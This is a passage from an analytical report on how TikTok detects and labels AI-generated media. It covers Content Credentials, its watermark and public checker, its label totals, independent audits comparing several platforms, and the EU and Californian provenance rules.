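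The seat gives TikTok more influence over the standard, but it is weak evidence of how TikTok handles users' files. Meta has had a seat since 2024, yet in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai.

In its July statement, reproduced in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026), TikTok also promised to test better ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, current events, money or medicine. These tests more directly address the problem AI Forensics documented a year earlier, when it followed hundreds of accounts that posted AI content in bulk. Such accounts have little reason to preserve a manifest, so TikTok needs another way to find them.

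### A public checking tool

In November 2026 TikTok opened a website where anyone can upload a file and find out whether it came from TikTok's AI tools. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that the site is part of TikTok's Transparency Center and doesn't require an account. The site checks for Content Credentials and for the invisible watermark, which TikTok calls VeraDura.

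According to *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026), TikTok's detector for content made with its own AI accepts images of up to 20 MB and videos and audio files of up to 100 MB, and TikTok doesn't store the files. The detector also covers content from CapCut, Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic, other apps from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

This partly makes up for the watermark being private. A journalist who finds a suspicious clip on another platform can now ask TikTok about it, even if the clip has lost its manifest. As far as TikTok has said, other platforms still can't use the watermark to label uploads automatically. The tool could also help someone remove the watermark, by letting them upload one altered copy after another until it no longer detects the mark. TikTok may have safeguards against this, but reports of the launch don't mention any.

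Phelippeaux (2026) pointed out in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* that the tool recognises only content made with TikTok's own tools. A fake news clip from another company's generator would normally produce no result, so the tool will probably help stop misinformation, as Hutchinson suggested it could, in only a minority of cases.

### Five billion labels

TikTok said in November 2025 that it had labelled over 1.3 billion AI-generated videos. The total passed 3 billion by July 2026 and, according to Elia, 5 billion by that November. TikTok gives only round numbers, but judging by them, it added about 7 million labels a day between the first two announcements and about 15 million a day between the last two.

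These totals combine every method of labelling. The first total included labels that creators switched on, that TikTok's detection models applied and that were based on Content Credentials. TikTok added watermarking to the list in July. Phelippeaux reported that the count goes back to 2023, before TikTok read any Content Credentials.

TikTok doesn't seem to have published a figure for Content Credentials alone. The closest figures are in its EU reports, which separate the labels creators add from those TikTok adds. In a summary of the figures for the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) said it had made labelling more consistent partly by extending Content Credentials to new features and adding a visible watermark to AI content made with the TikTok camera. The watermark certainly concerns TikTok's own tools, and the extension probably does too. This is consistent with the suspicion that much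 of the growth in automatic labels came from inside the app, but doesn't confirm it.

### Indicator's second audit

A running total can't show how many AI videos went unlabelled. Indicator tested this again in an audit published on 18 March 2026. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms as before. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105.

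TikTok's score was low but a clear improvement. In October 2025, TikTok had labelled only AI video from its own in-app tool. None of the files in the second audit came from a TikTok tool, so every label TikTok applied was on another company's content.

Some of the remaining failures began with the toolmakers. IPTC reported that Instagram recognised Meta AI images that TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not. It concluded that these three platforms were not checking the ordinary metadata, where Meta AI puts its marker. Google and OpenAI wrote manifests to different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's but not Google's.

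The device Indicator used to upload a file also affected the result, so two people could post the same picture on the same platform and get different outcomes.

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lacked only the will. IPTC's own account of the incompatible versions suggests the work is somewhat harder, but LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in the audit, so platforms could read at least those files. IPTC does not list TikTok among the platforms that did so.

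### The Maastricht and St. Gallen study

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen ran a smaller upload test with more AI tools on 21 September 2026. They asked each of ten tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for provenance signals, posted it from an empty account, and looked for an automatic label after 24 hours.

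TikTok labelled 10 of the 17 files, Instagram 14 and X seven. YouTube labelled five of the eight videos it received. *Drowning in AI Slop* gives these results for TikTok (SynthID is Google's invisible watermark, which other companies also use):

| AI tool | Machine-readable signals | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapCut | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Labelled |
| Grok | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Labelled |
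| Gemini | Content Credentials, other metadata, SynthID | Labelled | Labelled |
| Adobe | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Missed |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, other metadata, SynthID, OpenAI's own signal | Missed | Missed |
| Runway | Content Credentials, other metadata, SynthID | No file | Missed |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | No file | Labelled |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | Labelled | No file |
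| Kling AI | Other metadata | Labelled | Missed |
| Luma | None | Missed | Missed |

Eleven of the files came from tools whose Content Credentials the researchers could verify. TikTok labelled seven of these and missed four: both OpenAI files, the Runway image and the Adobe image. Excluding files from CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's parent company, TikTok labelled five of nine.

TikTok's failure to label the OpenAI and Runway files is hard to blame on the toolmakers, because Instagram and X labelled all three. The OpenAI failure is especially awkward because TikTok had also failed to label the clip from OpenAI's Sora in The Washington Post's test.

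TikTok did label three files without verifiable Content Credentials, from Meta AI, HappyHorse and Kling AI. All three had an AI marker in their ordinary metadata. TikTok may have started reading that marker after Indicator's audit, in which it did not recognise Meta AI's images. Its detection models, which it mentioned in November 2025, may also have identified the files. The researchers found only two detection methods in TikTok's public policies, the use of its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, so TikTok may be using methods it does not describe there.

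TikTok labelled the videos made with Adobe and Kling AI but not the images made with the same tools. Overall it labelled six of eight videos and four of nine images, but the sample is too small to establish that TikTok is worse at labelling images.

TikTok did better on visibility because it shows all its AI labels directly on the post, whereas Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the description, where viewers have to click to find them.

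#### What remained in downloaded files

The researchers also downloaded their posts and checked them again. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, including the manifests, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools check for generally survived. This supports the case for watermarks, but the researchers could not test TikTok's own because it had no public checker yet.

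TikTok was the only platform that consistently embedded its own AI label in the downloaded files. The researchers found it in the ordinary metadata and with the Verify tool. TikTok (2024) had promised that the credentials it attached would remain after download, and in this test they did, even on content from other companies' tools. But TikTok's record replaces the original one. Someone who downloads a labelled Gemini video can learn that TikTok labelled it as AI-generated, but may no longer find Google's manifest, which recorded how the video was made.

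This also makes a missed label more serious, because the downloaded file will usually have neither the original manifest nor an AI label from TikTok.

#### Labels on other people's posts

For another part of the study, the researchers collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms at the end of August by searching for keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some about AI. Creators had applied 37% of the AI labels on the TikTok posts, compared with nearly all of them in AI Forensics' first study, in June 2025. The two studies searched for different things, but TikTok's own EU figures show the same shift towards automatic labels.

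The researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among those found with keywords about politics, security and similar subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 had a platform label. These figures cover all four platforms, and the sample included too few deepfakes from TikTok to give a reliable rate for that platform alone. The researchers counted content as fabricated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

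### Why the audits don't form a clean trend

In tests, TikTok labelled almost none of the AI-generated content from outside tools in October 2025, a third in March 2026 and 59% in September. Its labelling probably improved, but the tests differ too much to say by how much.

Indicator's first audit included TikTok's own tool, its second used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the Maastricht and St. Gallen test used ten tools and one short prompt. In the September test, TikTok labelled three of the five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one different result would change that score by 20 percentage points. The 17 files were not a random sample of AI content, but even if they had been, 10 labels would be compatible with a true labelling rate anywhere from about 36% to 78%.

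Toolmakers also changed their practices between tests. Indicator noted in March that Google was applying C2PA metadata more consistently than in October, which could have raised TikTok's score without any change at TikTok.

### What EU and Californian law require

TikTok made its 2024 promise voluntarily, but EU law now imposes some similar requirements. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output, such as metadata or invisible watermarks. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the requirement may not yet have applied to some of the tools in the September test.

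This duty matters to TikTok as a toolmaker as well as a platform because it offers its own AI tools. Wu presented the watermark partly as a way to comply with such rules. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose this, but the Act exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity, which could include many TikTok users.

EU law is less specific about what platforms must do with other companies' marks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including TikTok, to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't make them compulsory. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend such labels and recommend keeping them on content when people reshare it. Failing to label one OpenAI image is therefore unlikely to break EU law by itself.

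California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, comes closer to what TikTok promised. It amended the state's AI Transparency Act and moved the start of large AI toolmakers' duties to 2 August 2026. From that date, these companies must put provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from those systems. TikTok's November checker closely matches that description.

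As enacted, AB 853 will require large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that content is AI-generated, and let them inspect it. Platforms also must not knowingly remove such data where keeping it is technically feasible. TikTok was still removing most of this data in the September test, a little over three months before the requirements take effect.
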